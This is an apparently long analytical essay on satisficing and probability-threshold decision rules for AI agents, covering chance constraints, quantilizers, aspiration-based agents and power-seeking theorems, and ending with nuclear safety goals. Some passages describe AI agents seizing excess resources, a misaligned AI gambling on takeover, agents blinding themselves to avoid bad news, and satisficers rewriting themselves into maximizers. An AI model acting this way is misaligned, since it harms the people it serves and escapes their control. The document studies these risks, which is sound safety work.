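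Another condition matters more for satisficing. If one policy scores at least as well as another from every state the agent might reach, it should also score at least as well when the state is chosen at random. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this indifference to mixtures and show that backward planning can fail without it. Expected utilities have this property, and so does a rule that accepts only certain success.

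A 95% requirement does not have it. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability.

| Policy | Success from state 1 | Success from state 2 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| B | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |

Both policies meet the requirement in state 1 and miss it in state 2, so an algorithm that recorded only "pass" or "fail" for each state would treat them as equal, even though A meets the requirement overall and B falls far short. With a single threshold, the agent can avoid this problem by finding the policy with the highest probability of success and then checking whether it reaches 95%. With several thresholds, there may be no policy that maximizes every probability at once, so the agent needs another method.

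### Several requirements on one policy

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study the general problem. A multi-constraint percentile query asks whether some policy satisfies

P(Xᵢ ≥ xᵢ) ≥ pᵢ for every i from 1 to q,

where each Xᵢ is a result such as the total reward, xᵢ is the required level and pᵢ is the required probability. For costs such as time, the inequality inside the brackets points the other way. A traveller might want to arrive within 30 minutes on at least half of all days and within an hour on at least 95%, while keeping fuel use below some limit on half of them. The requirements are separate, so the days with low fuel use need not be the days with fast journeys.

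For totals that can only grow, such as time and fuel, the method again adds the running totals to the state. It stops counting a total once that total exceeds the largest threshold, since all higher values are equally bad. Each requirement then becomes a minimum probability of reaching a particular set of enlarged states.

If the process stops on reaching any of these states, a linear program can find a suitable policy. Its variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The probability of reaching a state is a weighted sum of these numbers, so each requirement is a linear inequality, and a computer can check them all together.

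The policy may have to randomize, as in the earlier coin toss between two unacceptable plans. Randour and colleagues prove that this can happen with every kind of result they study, including totals and long-run averages.

The policy may also need a lot of memory. In one example, an agent passes k forks where chance sends it left or right, then k forks where it chooses for itself. It must be certain to go left at one fork in each matching pair and right at the other, so it has to remember every random turn. This takes 2^k memory states, or more than a million when k is 20.

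Adding totals to the state also greatly increases the computation needed. A model with 1,000 states and a largest threshold of 100 grows to about 102,000 states with one running total, 10.4 million with two and 1.06 billion with three. Adding thresholds on the same total takes much less computation. If all the requirements concern the same endpoint, such as arrival at one destination, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of thresholds, but still exponentially with the number of different totals. A village can therefore add a fifth grain threshold with far less extra computation than it would need to add requirements for water, fuel and money.

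Survival targets for different dates are nested. Anyone who survives 1,000 years has also survived 100, so the histories that meet the later target are a subset of those that meet the earlier one. Randour and colleagues show that an algorithm can solve such nested problems in polynomial time, and that the policy needs memory proportional only to the number of targets. The algorithm takes the model as given, however, so a planner would still have to know the probabilities for the next 1,000 years.

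At the other extreme, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable policy exists when there are four totals that can fall as well as rise and no limit on the number of steps. The proof uses the totals to simulate a simple computer with two counters, so that a suitable policy exists exactly when the computer runs for ever. No algorithm can decide that for every program. Discounted totals are also difficult, because an exact method would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Randour and colleagues offer an approximate algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or, when the totals are very close to the thresholds, "unknown". The planner can make this uncertain zone as narrow as desired but cannot eliminate it.

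### After good luck and after bad luck

These methods evaluate a policy once, at the start. An agent that reapplies its requirement at every step can end up with a policy it would have rejected at the start.

Suppose the village requires a 60% chance of getting its 200 tonnes, and applies this requirement again after the first season. If the first risky harvest was good, two safe harvests will certainly provide the other 100 tonnes. But the village could plant the risky crop again, and a third time if the second harvest fails. This plan succeeds 75% of the time, so it meets the requirement. If the risky seed is cheaper, the village may well choose it.

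If the first harvest failed, the best remaining policy has only a 25% chance of success. No policy meets the requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer the 25% chance to giving up. Even if the village does its best after a bad start, its overall chance of success is now 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%. If it gives up instead, the chance is 37.5%.

Economists call this kind of conflict between earlier and later judgments time inconsistency. It can be much worse when the number of steps has no limit. In the card game, a player who requires a 50% chance of survival may draw up to six cards. If the player applies the requirement afresh after every card, they may always draw six more, and if they keep drawing, they will die with probability 1.

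One remedy is to keep track of risk as well as grain. At the start, the village gives each situation that might arise its own limit on the chance of failure. If situation s arises with probability pₛ and has a limit of dₛ, the limits must satisfy

Σ pₛ dₛ ≤ α,

where α is the risk allowance for the whole policy, here 40%. After a bad first harvest, the lowest possible chance of failure is 75%. This uses 0.5 × 75% = 37.5 percentage points of the allowance and leaves 2.5 points for the other case. Since that case also has a probability of 50%, the village may accept at most a 5% chance of failure after a good harvest.

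The limits now give useful guidance in both cases. After a good harvest, the village must plant the safe crop, because the risky one brings a 25% chance of failure. After a bad harvest, it must keep trying, because 75% is both its limit and the best it can do. Some aspiration-based AI designs carry targets forward in a similar way.

But a villager might ask why the limit after a good harvest should be 5% when the village was willing to accept 40% at the start. The answer depends on the possibility of a failed harvest, which did not happen. As with the coin toss, the case for keeping to the original policy is stronger if the problem comes up many times. A village that follows that policy will succeed in 62.5% of three-season periods over the long run, while one that applies the requirement afresh may succeed in only half.

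### When an agent would rather not know

Reapplying a probability constraint after each piece of news can also give information a negative value. Suppose an agent must keep its risk of failure at or below 5%, and there is a 4% chance that the world is in a bad state. A cheap plan costs 1 and fails only in the bad state, while a robust plan costs 100 and never fails. The agent can choose the cheap plan because its risk of failure is only 4%.

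Now suppose the agent can find out the state before choosing. In the bad state, the cheap plan is certain to fail, so the agent must pay 100. Its expected cost rises from 1 to 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.96. An agent that minimizes expected cost within the constraint would therefore pay up to 3.96 to avoid learning the state.

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, drew attention to this problem with an example in which information had negative value and perfect information was worth even less than imperfect information. The same happens here if an imperfect alarm sounds in half of all bad states and never in a good one. The agent pays 100 when it hears the alarm, which happens 2% of the time. When the alarm is silent, the chance of the bad state is about 2%, so the cheap plan is acceptable. The expected cost is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.98. The alarm is therefore worth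 −1.98 and perfect information is worth −3.96.

An agent that maximizes expected utility never has this problem with free information, because it can always ignore the information and act as it would have without it. The constrained agent can't ignore it, because the information changes the probability to which the constraint applies. A company required to keep its estimated risk below 5% would have a similar reason not to inspect its own equipment.

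The problem disappears if the agent applies the constraint once, to the whole policy, which specifies what to do after each possible piece of news. "Choose the cheap plan whatever the news" still fails 4% of the time overall, so it is acceptable. More generally, free information can't increase the lowest achievable cost, because every policy that was available without the information is still available, with the same cost and overall risk.

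The table compares the two approaches at two limits, for an agent that does not randomize.

| Limit on failure | Cost without information | Cost with perfect information, limit applied after the news | Cost with perfect information, limit applied to the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.96 | 1 |
| 3% | 100 | 4.96 | 4.96 |

At a limit of 3%, an uninformed agent has to choose the robust plan every time, so information is valuable under both approaches. Whether the agent wants the information therefore depends on whether the limit is above or below 4%.

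Judging the whole policy has a serious drawback. At a 5% limit, an agent that knows it is in the bad state can still choose the cheap plan, even though failure is now certain and spending 100 would prevent it. This may be sensible when the failure is a late delivery, but if a dam collapsed, few people would accept the explanation that the operator had planned to let it fail in 4% of cases. Unless the agent adds something to the constraint, it has to choose between a rule that rewards ignorance and one that allows it to accept a disaster it foresees.

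### Replies to Blau

Charnes and Cooper (1975), who had introduced chance constraints, answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They noted that he had derived his results from what he called a "basic" chance-constrained model, and complained that he had only sketched his wider objections about the contrast between Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics. The choice of model matters because a chance constraint can limit either the total probability of failure or the probability of failure given some news. In the example, only the conditional constraint makes the agent avoid information.

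Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) thought the problem was more fundamental. They compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can take corrective action after seeing the outcome and includes the cost of that action in the plan. Under some conditions, a chance-constrained problem and a recourse problem have the same solution. Hogan and his colleagues argued that this mathematical equivalence is not economic equivalence, and that much of the practical value is lost in going from one to the other. They found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints took the necessary care, and concluded that the technique was "seriously deficient".

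In the example with the bad state, the two methods can lead to the same plan but assign different values to information. Suppose a failure costs 1,000 to repair. Without information, the cheap plan has an expected cost of 1 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 41, which is less than the robust plan's cost of 100, so the agent makes the same choice as it would under the 5% limit. With perfect information, the agent chooses the robust plan only in the bad state and pays 4.96 on average. The information is therefore worth 36.04, whereas under the 5% limit it was worth −3.96.

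After a further exchange between Jagannathan and LaValle, Nau (1987) re-examined in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* whether chance-constrained problems are equivalent to Bayesian utility maximization. He used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to show how difficult it is to explain the value of information in terms of chance constraints alone. In the example above, this is difficult because a 5% limit does not specify how bad a failure is, so it can't determine how much a warning is worth.

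The case for including the cost of failure is therefore strong when that cost can be estimated, as with a late delivery or a broken machine. It is weaker for human extinction, which is irreversible and very hard to price. A planner who uses a probability constraint because failure has no available price can apply it to the whole policy and add a separate duty to prevent any failure that becomes foreseeable, unless prevention would require giving up too much. But the planner must then decide how much is too much, which brings back part of the pricing problem that the constraint was meant to avoid.

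### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

An agent's attitude to risk can also change during a task even without a probability constraint. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. An agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, so it ignores any part of a loss beyond that amount.

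One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. Suppose the budget is 10 and the assistant can give three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Change in satisfaction | Average change | Average change with losses capped at 10 | Chance that the conversation can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 (100%) | +1 | +1 | 100% |
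| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | +7 | +8 | 90% |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | +4.5 | +9 | 95% |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average. With one round left, though, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. If its budget is low but many rounds remain, it asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly, since ending early would forfeit all later rewards. When its budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer.

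Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of these results for a general class of problems. Agents with large enough budgets choose the action with the highest expected reward, and the budget needed for this shrinks as the end approaches. Under certain conditions, agents with small budgets put survival first when the horizon is long and take risks when it is short. The village behaves similarly when it needs 200 tonnes with two seasons left and gambles on both, but it does so because it must reach a threshold, not because its losses are capped.

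These shifts can harm the person who employs the agent. A company that goes bankrupt may leave its owner with debts that the AI system managing its money didn't take into account. Increasing the penalty for large losses doesn't help, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its remaining budget. The employer can instead increase the reward for safer outcomes, but this is certain to work only if some action never leads to any of the outcomes that the dangerous action can produce. An agent that plans for only a few rounds may also take risks that an employer who cares about many more rounds would reject.

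Limiting the probability that the conversation ends would not solve the assistant's problem either. Requiring at least a 95% chance of continuing would rule out the moderate answer, which has a 90% chance, and allow the very detailed one. Like any single threshold, this limit does not account for the size of a failure.

The study also includes a small test on five language models. Each model started with $1 and could choose a silver coin, which always paid $1, or a gold coin, which won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final sum of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver, because a player with $1 can lose only $1. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better.

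All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also chose silver. The three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly, and gold when it allowed them plenty of computation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not present this as statistical evidence, and newer models have since replaced all five. The prompt told the models to maximize their expected returns, so gold was the correct choice. The test therefore gives some indication of which models could work out the best move, but very little indication of how much risk they would take without that instruction.

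## Choosing among the plans that meet the constraints

Several plans may meet the constraints, but an agent can follow only one, so it needs a further rule for choosing among them. That rule can affect the remaining risk as much as the threshold does.

Suppose the village requires at least a 95% chance of 60 tonnes and can buy six mixes of seed.

| Mix | Chance of less than 60 tonnes | Average harvest |
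|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 80 |
| 2 | 1% | 90 |
| 3 | 2% | 100 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 110 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 118 |
| 6 | 8% | 130 |

The first five mixes are acceptable. If the village raised its risk allowance from 5% to 10%, mix 6 would be acceptable too. The next table gives the risk of a harvest below 60 tonnes under several selection rules.

| Selection rule | Risk with a 5% allowance | Risk with a 10% allowance |
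|---|---|---|
| First acceptable mix, checking from mix 1 upward | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| First acceptable mix, checking from mix 6 downward | 4.8% | 8% |
| Highest average harvest | 4.8% | 8% |
| Random draw, each mix equally likely | 2.3% | 3.25% |
| Average harvest of 85 to 105 tonnes, random draw if several qualify | 1.5% | 1.5% |

### The first acceptable plan

Simon's original rule is to take the first acceptable plan. This saves effort, but the risk then depends on the order of the search. A farmer will probably start with familiar crops, whose dangers people know, while a computer may start with any plan.

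In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI that needs only a 95% chance of making a certain number of paperclips. It could meet that target by building a modest factory or by seizing far more resources than the job requires. If it finds the extreme plan first, it has no reason to keep looking. A designer can make the system start with plans that people commonly use, but then much of the safety comes from the order of the search and little from the threshold.

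A search can also fail to end. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning agent that explores until its rewards reach a satisfaction level, and finds that the agent keeps exploring if the level is too high. The paper also examines adjusting the level in response to experience. Adjusting it makes sense for someone looking for an apartment, but a survival target that drops whenever it is hard to meet gives little protection.

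### Maximizing something else within the set

Telser's rule picks the acceptable plan with the highest mean. If plans with higher means are always riskier, this plan will be at or near the risk limit, because a planner below the limit could raise the mean by taking more risk. The exception is when the plan with the highest mean overall is already within the limit, in which case the constraint makes no difference.

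This approach is common in machine learning. For example, *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a method that meets its quantile constraints and achieves higher returns than rival methods.

Maximizing is more dangerous when the planner has to estimate the risks. Suppose that 80 of 100 available plans are safe and always pass the 5% test. The other 20 are more productive but have a true risk of 8%, and each has a 5% chance of passing because of an error in the estimate. A maximizer will choose a dangerous plan whenever at least one passes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A planner who drew at random from the plans that passed would choose a dangerous one only about 1% of the time. Searching more plans makes the problem worse for the maximizer, which is almost certain to choose a dangerous plan if there are 200 of them.

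An agent's goal can be wrong as well as its estimates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximizes a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can improve on present performance with the same proxy. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would prevent the bad result if the agent measured that probability correctly. But if the limit applied to a proxy for danger, the agent might find plans that were dangerous in ways the proxy missed.

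### Random choice and quantilizers

Choosing a plan at random requires giving each plan a probability. If every listed plan gets the same probability, the result depends on how the plans are listed. For example, if a merchant sold mix 5 in ten colours of sack and the village counted each colour as a separate plan, it would choose mix 5 in 71% of draws.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer uses a reference distribution instead, such as the probability that a person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

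The quantilizer's main advantage is a limit on costs that its utility function leaves out. Let γ(a) be the reference probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) any cost that is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction q can increase the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/q, so

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from the reference distribution. This bound holds even for a cost the designer never considered.

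Suppose a trading system evaluates actions only by profit. One in 10,000 of the actions a human trader might take would crash the market, and these are also the most profitable.

| Agent | Chance of a crash | Average profit rank of the action (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the human (q = 1) | 0.01% | 50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 95 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 99.5 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 |

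The bound also shows how to choose q for a given risk allowance. If the human's chance of causing disaster is b and the allowance is α, any q of at least b/α is safe enough. With b at 0.01% and α at 1%, q can be as low as 0.01. If b is greater than α, even imitating the human exactly exceeds the allowance.

The forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* summarizes Taylor's optimality theorem. If an agent knows nothing about the true cost except that the reference distribution keeps its expected value within some bound, it can't do better than quantilize. The post also describes sampling N actions and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. The chance that a given action is among N samples is at most N times its reference probability, so the expected cost is at most N times that of the reference distribution. With ten samples, the chosen action has an average percentile rank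 of about 91, compared with 95 for a quantilizer with the same bound.

Both methods depend heavily on the reference distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the factor of 1/q can apply at every step. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual actions in a row, and a person has a 10% chance of taking each one, so the person causes the disaster one time in a million. If each of these actions ranks in the top 10% at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately is certain to take all six.

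Quantilizing over whole policies restores the original bound, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent might face. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a discussion in the Forethought newsletter.

### Target ranges and the apple shopper

The SatisfIA project studies AI agents that do not maximize anything about the state of the world. It gives them goals called aspirations, which are constraints on the probability distribution of measured results. For example, an aspiration for a spaceship might specify its expected position in a week and a maximum standard deviation. The simplest kind sets the expected total of one quantity to an exact value rather than a minimum, which would still permit the agent to maximize.

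In one of the project's examples, an agent shops for apples with an aspiration of 2.5 on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with a probability of 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

The agent first works out the range of expected totals each action allows. Walking can give 3 to 6 apples, public transport can give 2 to 4, and staying at home always gives 0. The agent then picks one action that can give 2.5 or less and one that can give 2.5 or more. Suppose it picks staying at home and walking. The closest it can get to 2.5 by walking is 3, so it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an expected total of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

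If the agent picks public transport instead, it doesn't need to mix at this stage, since 2.5 lies within the range from 2 to 4. Because 2.5 is a quarter of the way along that range, the agent's target on reaching the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It therefore buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Its expected total is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

A cruder agent could also hit the target by randomizing between getting as many apples as possible and getting none.

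| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Take public transport | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 2.5 |
| Get the most or get none | 58.3% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.5 |

All three methods fulfil the aspiration, but only the first gives at least an 80% chance of three apples. The algorithm guarantees the expectation but does not guarantee any quantile. The project's researchers warn that the crude method would be catastrophic for a task such as restoring the climate, because the agent might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

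*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, so any average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable. At each step, the agent chooses actions and updates its aspiration so that the expected totals stay within the set. The guarantee holds only if the agent's model of the environment is correct and the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

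This method can handle quantile constraints if the designer gives each threshold its own crude score, 1 if the harvest reaches it and 0 if not, like the earlier score for harvests. The acceptable set can then require an expected score of 0.95 for reaching 60 tonnes and 0.99 for reaching 30. The agent also has to keep a running total, as in the three-season example.

Avoiding overshoot makes sense for apples, money or resource use, where an unusually large total may be a sign that something has gone wrong. It makes much less sense for safety, because an agent told to keep the probability of survival between 99% and 99.5% would have to reject a plan with a 99.9% chance of survival.

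Aspirations also leave the agent many actions to choose from. Dima and colleagues propose choosing among them using safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour, but these criteria are heuristic and the guarantee does not cover them.

### Satisficers that become maximizers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent with a target for its expected utility has no reason not to turn itself into a maximizer. His example is an agent that needs an expected total of nine paperclips, which it can achieve with a 90% chance of making ten. Working out how to do this may be complicated. If the agent can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer may be easier, and a maximizer will achieve at least as high an expected total as a satisficer would. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless they have very well-designed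 rules against becoming maximizers.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse the offer and get ten, which would bring her expected total to nine.

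Sally could also meet her target by choosing a whole policy before the toss and sticking to it, without changing her general approach to decisions. Armstrong took the example to show that a satisficer who plans like this already behaves as a maximizer. That is true here because her target equals the highest total she can expect, so only one policy is acceptable. If she needed only 8.5, she could accept the nine paperclips.

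The argument is weaker when the target is a probability. A player in the card game who requires a 90% chance of survival has a good reason not to become an expected-utility maximizer, since a maximizer keeps drawing until it dies. But the player could become an agent that maximizes the chance of survival. If there is only one threshold, such an agent meets the requirement whenever any agent can, so a version of the argument still holds.

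Two thresholds can defeat this version too. In the earlier coin-toss example, plans F and G both failed, but some random mixtures of them passed. No utility function ranks such a mixture above both plans, so an agent that turned itself into a maximizer could not be sure of meeting both requirements. But this defence works only when every acceptable option is such a mixture.

Another commenter suggested giving the agent a utility of 1 if the expected total is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. The agent would then strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot that range. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and agreed that the remaining dispute was about words.

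An agent can also delegate to a maximizer without becoming one. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare this to a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant. They expect that training an AI to be lazy would fix the problem only superficially. In their view, pushing as hard as possible towards a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and building nothing that pushes harder. They base this prediction on their reading of past research and don't offer a proof.

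MIRI suggests that quantilizers may avoid the problem. Building a maximizer can be an effective way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize, because it may be very unlikely under the reference distribution. If the reference distribution is based on people who would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would build one at most one time in 10,000. The protection would be much weaker if the reference distribution came from programmers, who often build optimizing software.

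### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many kinds of agent, including satisficers and quantilizers, tend to choose options that keep more outcomes open. In one of their examples, a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right.

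Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order, to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, while a satisficer picks at random from those with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer's chance of staying alive | Satisficer's chance of staying alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 50% |
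| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 100% |

The maximizer stays alive in four of the six cases. The satisficer always stays alive in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. Averaged over the six cases, each has a 2/3 chance of staying alive. An agent that ignored the utilities and picked an outcome at random would have the same chance, since two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

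The general theorem compares a small set of options, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. Here A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2. For any utility function, the same numbers can be assigned to the outcomes in different orders. At least n times as many of these orders make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. Turner and Tadepalli prove this by swapping the utilities of A and one of its copies. If the agent favoured A before the swap, it favours B afterwards, and each copy gives a different swap.

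The theorem covers any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. This includes an agent that picks at random from the plans with at least a 95% chance of success, because that chance is the expected value of a utility that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The proof also seems to work for several thresholds on the same outcome, because swapping two outcomes changes every threshold's probability in the same way.

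The theorem's relevance to real systems depends on its assumptions. The larger set must contain exact copies of the smaller one, and swapping a copy with the smaller set must leave the full set of options unchanged. The result for quantilizers assumes a uniform reference distribution, so it doesn't apply to a quantilizer whose reference distribution gives little weight to seizing resources. "Most" utility functions also means most reorderings of the same numbers, and developers don't choose goals by randomly reordering utilities.

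Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which examines similar arguments, does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. The theorem is best read as a reason not to assume that satisficing prevents power-seeking. It does not estimate how likely power-seeking is.

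### Driving a probability ever closer to certainty

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any AI with complex goals would have some use for more resources. A single goal that it can never fully satisfy, or never be certain it has achieved, is enough to keep it wanting more, even if it has satisfied all its other goals. An AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could keep spending energy on making sure that the car was red and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

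This is a strong objection to an agent that maximizes the probability of success, but it does not directly affect an agent that requires a 99% probability of success and has reached it, because extra certainty has no value for that agent.

The agent could still return to the same behaviour in several ways. If it breaks ties by maximizing something else, that second goal may be impossible to satisfy. If the target is permanent survival, the agent may have to defend against threats for ever. If it repeatedly checks a 99% requirement, it has to act whenever new evidence lowers its estimate of the probability below that level.

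An agent that wanted to avoid this would need a safety margin. If its estimates are consistent, meaning it never expects the next one to be higher or lower than the current one, the argument for the earlier danger score applies. If it now puts the risk of failure at 0.1%, it has at most a 10% chance of ever seeing that estimate rise to 1%. An agent that must keep meeting its target therefore has a reason to seek more than a 99% chance of success. Armstrong points out a worse possibility. The agent could blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimated chance of success could never fall if it received no new information. Applying the requirement only once, to the whole policy, removes both incentives.

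Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes changing how the agent values resources instead of setting a threshold. It recommends constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how much it already has. For example, the agent's utility could be 1 − e^(−w), where w is the amount of resources it has. One unit for certain then has a utility of 0.63, so the agent prefers it to a 60% chance of unlimited resources, which has an expected utility of 0.6. A misaligned AI with this attitude might accept payment to cooperate with people instead of gambling on taking over.

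*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a forum post, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about satisfying an AI's preferences. It argues that some unintended preferences may be easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high reward that does not depend on influence over the outside world, and that refusing to satisfy them could needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. Satisfying these preferences would help if they were the AI's main reason to resist control, but it would not answer the argument that a single preference without a limit is reason enough to resist.

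### Preventing good for no reason

Satisficing consequentialism holds that an act is morally permissible if its results are good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), the philosopher Ben Bradley argues that every version of this view permits people to prevent a better outcome for no reason, as long as the result is still good enough.

The same is true of constraints on a distribution. If mix 1 is growing in the fields, a villager could secretly replace it with mix 5 and raise the risk of hunger from 0.2% to 4.8% without breaking the 95% requirement. Mix 5 at least has a higher average harvest, but the villager could also burn part of a 100-tonne harvest, as long as 60 tonnes were left.

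One remedy is to rule out any plan that is worse than another acceptable plan in some respect and better in none. The villager could no longer burn the grain, but the village could still choose any of the first five mixes, because each higher average comes with a higher risk. But if only one quantity matters and there is no uncertainty, the remedy amounts to maximizing it.

This conflicts with target ranges, which require the agent to turn down some results that look better. The apple shopper must sometimes stay at home when it could easily have bought three apples. If apples are all that matter and nothing can go wrong, staying at home gives up a better result for no reason. The SatisfIA researchers defend target ranges on the grounds that the measured quantity may leave out something important, and pursuing it to an extreme may do harm that the agent cannot see.

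Both concerns are reasonable, and a designer can address both. An agent could reject any plan that adds a risk of disaster without a compensating benefit, and also keep its production and resource use within a normal range. It would then sometimes produce less than it safely could.

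## How thresholds are set in practice

The rules in the last section all take the threshold as given, but regulators of reactors, factories and banks have had to choose one. Some compared the risk with risks that people already bear, or judged what people would tolerate. Others adopted a convention or derived the threshold from the cost of safety.

### Comparison with everyday risks

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, adopted safety goals with two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the time, accidents killed roughly 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year and cancer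 killed roughly 20, so the objectives correspond to annual risks of death of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000.

The NRC wanted a nuclear plant to add no significant risk to the lives of its neighbours. That aim doesn't determine whether "significant" starts at 0.1% or somewhere else, and many industry commenters preferred 1%.

Others used the same method and got quite different numbers. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes several rival proposals. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year, the level of routine risks people normally accept, and a much lower target for designers. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person, arguing that this would not noticeably raise anyone's yearly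 risk of death. The highest of these figures is 200 times the NRC's limit for prompt deaths, though they don't measure exactly the same thing as the NRC's.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. In 1980 it proposed using the low end of that range as the limit for nuclear plants, which should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity and aim for fewer than two.

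Comparing risks one at a time also ignores how they add up. A regulator who looks at each industry separately would approve one that raises the risk of accidental death by 0.1%, because the increase makes little difference, but would then approve a thousand such industries, which together would double the risk.

The outcome level matters as much as the probability. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of operating a reactor. They counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to more radiation than the reactor siting rules allowed. Three years later the advisory committee proposed the same probability for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, which made its threshold considerably more lenient.

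Estimates of deaths from a reactor accident are very uncertain, so in 1982 the NRC also proposed a limit on an earlier event, a large-scale core melt, which should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A country with 100 reactors at that limit would have one core melt a century on average. The 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its risk. The goals were never a regulation, but they influenced how the NRC later decided whether to require improvements at existing plants.

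### What people will tolerate

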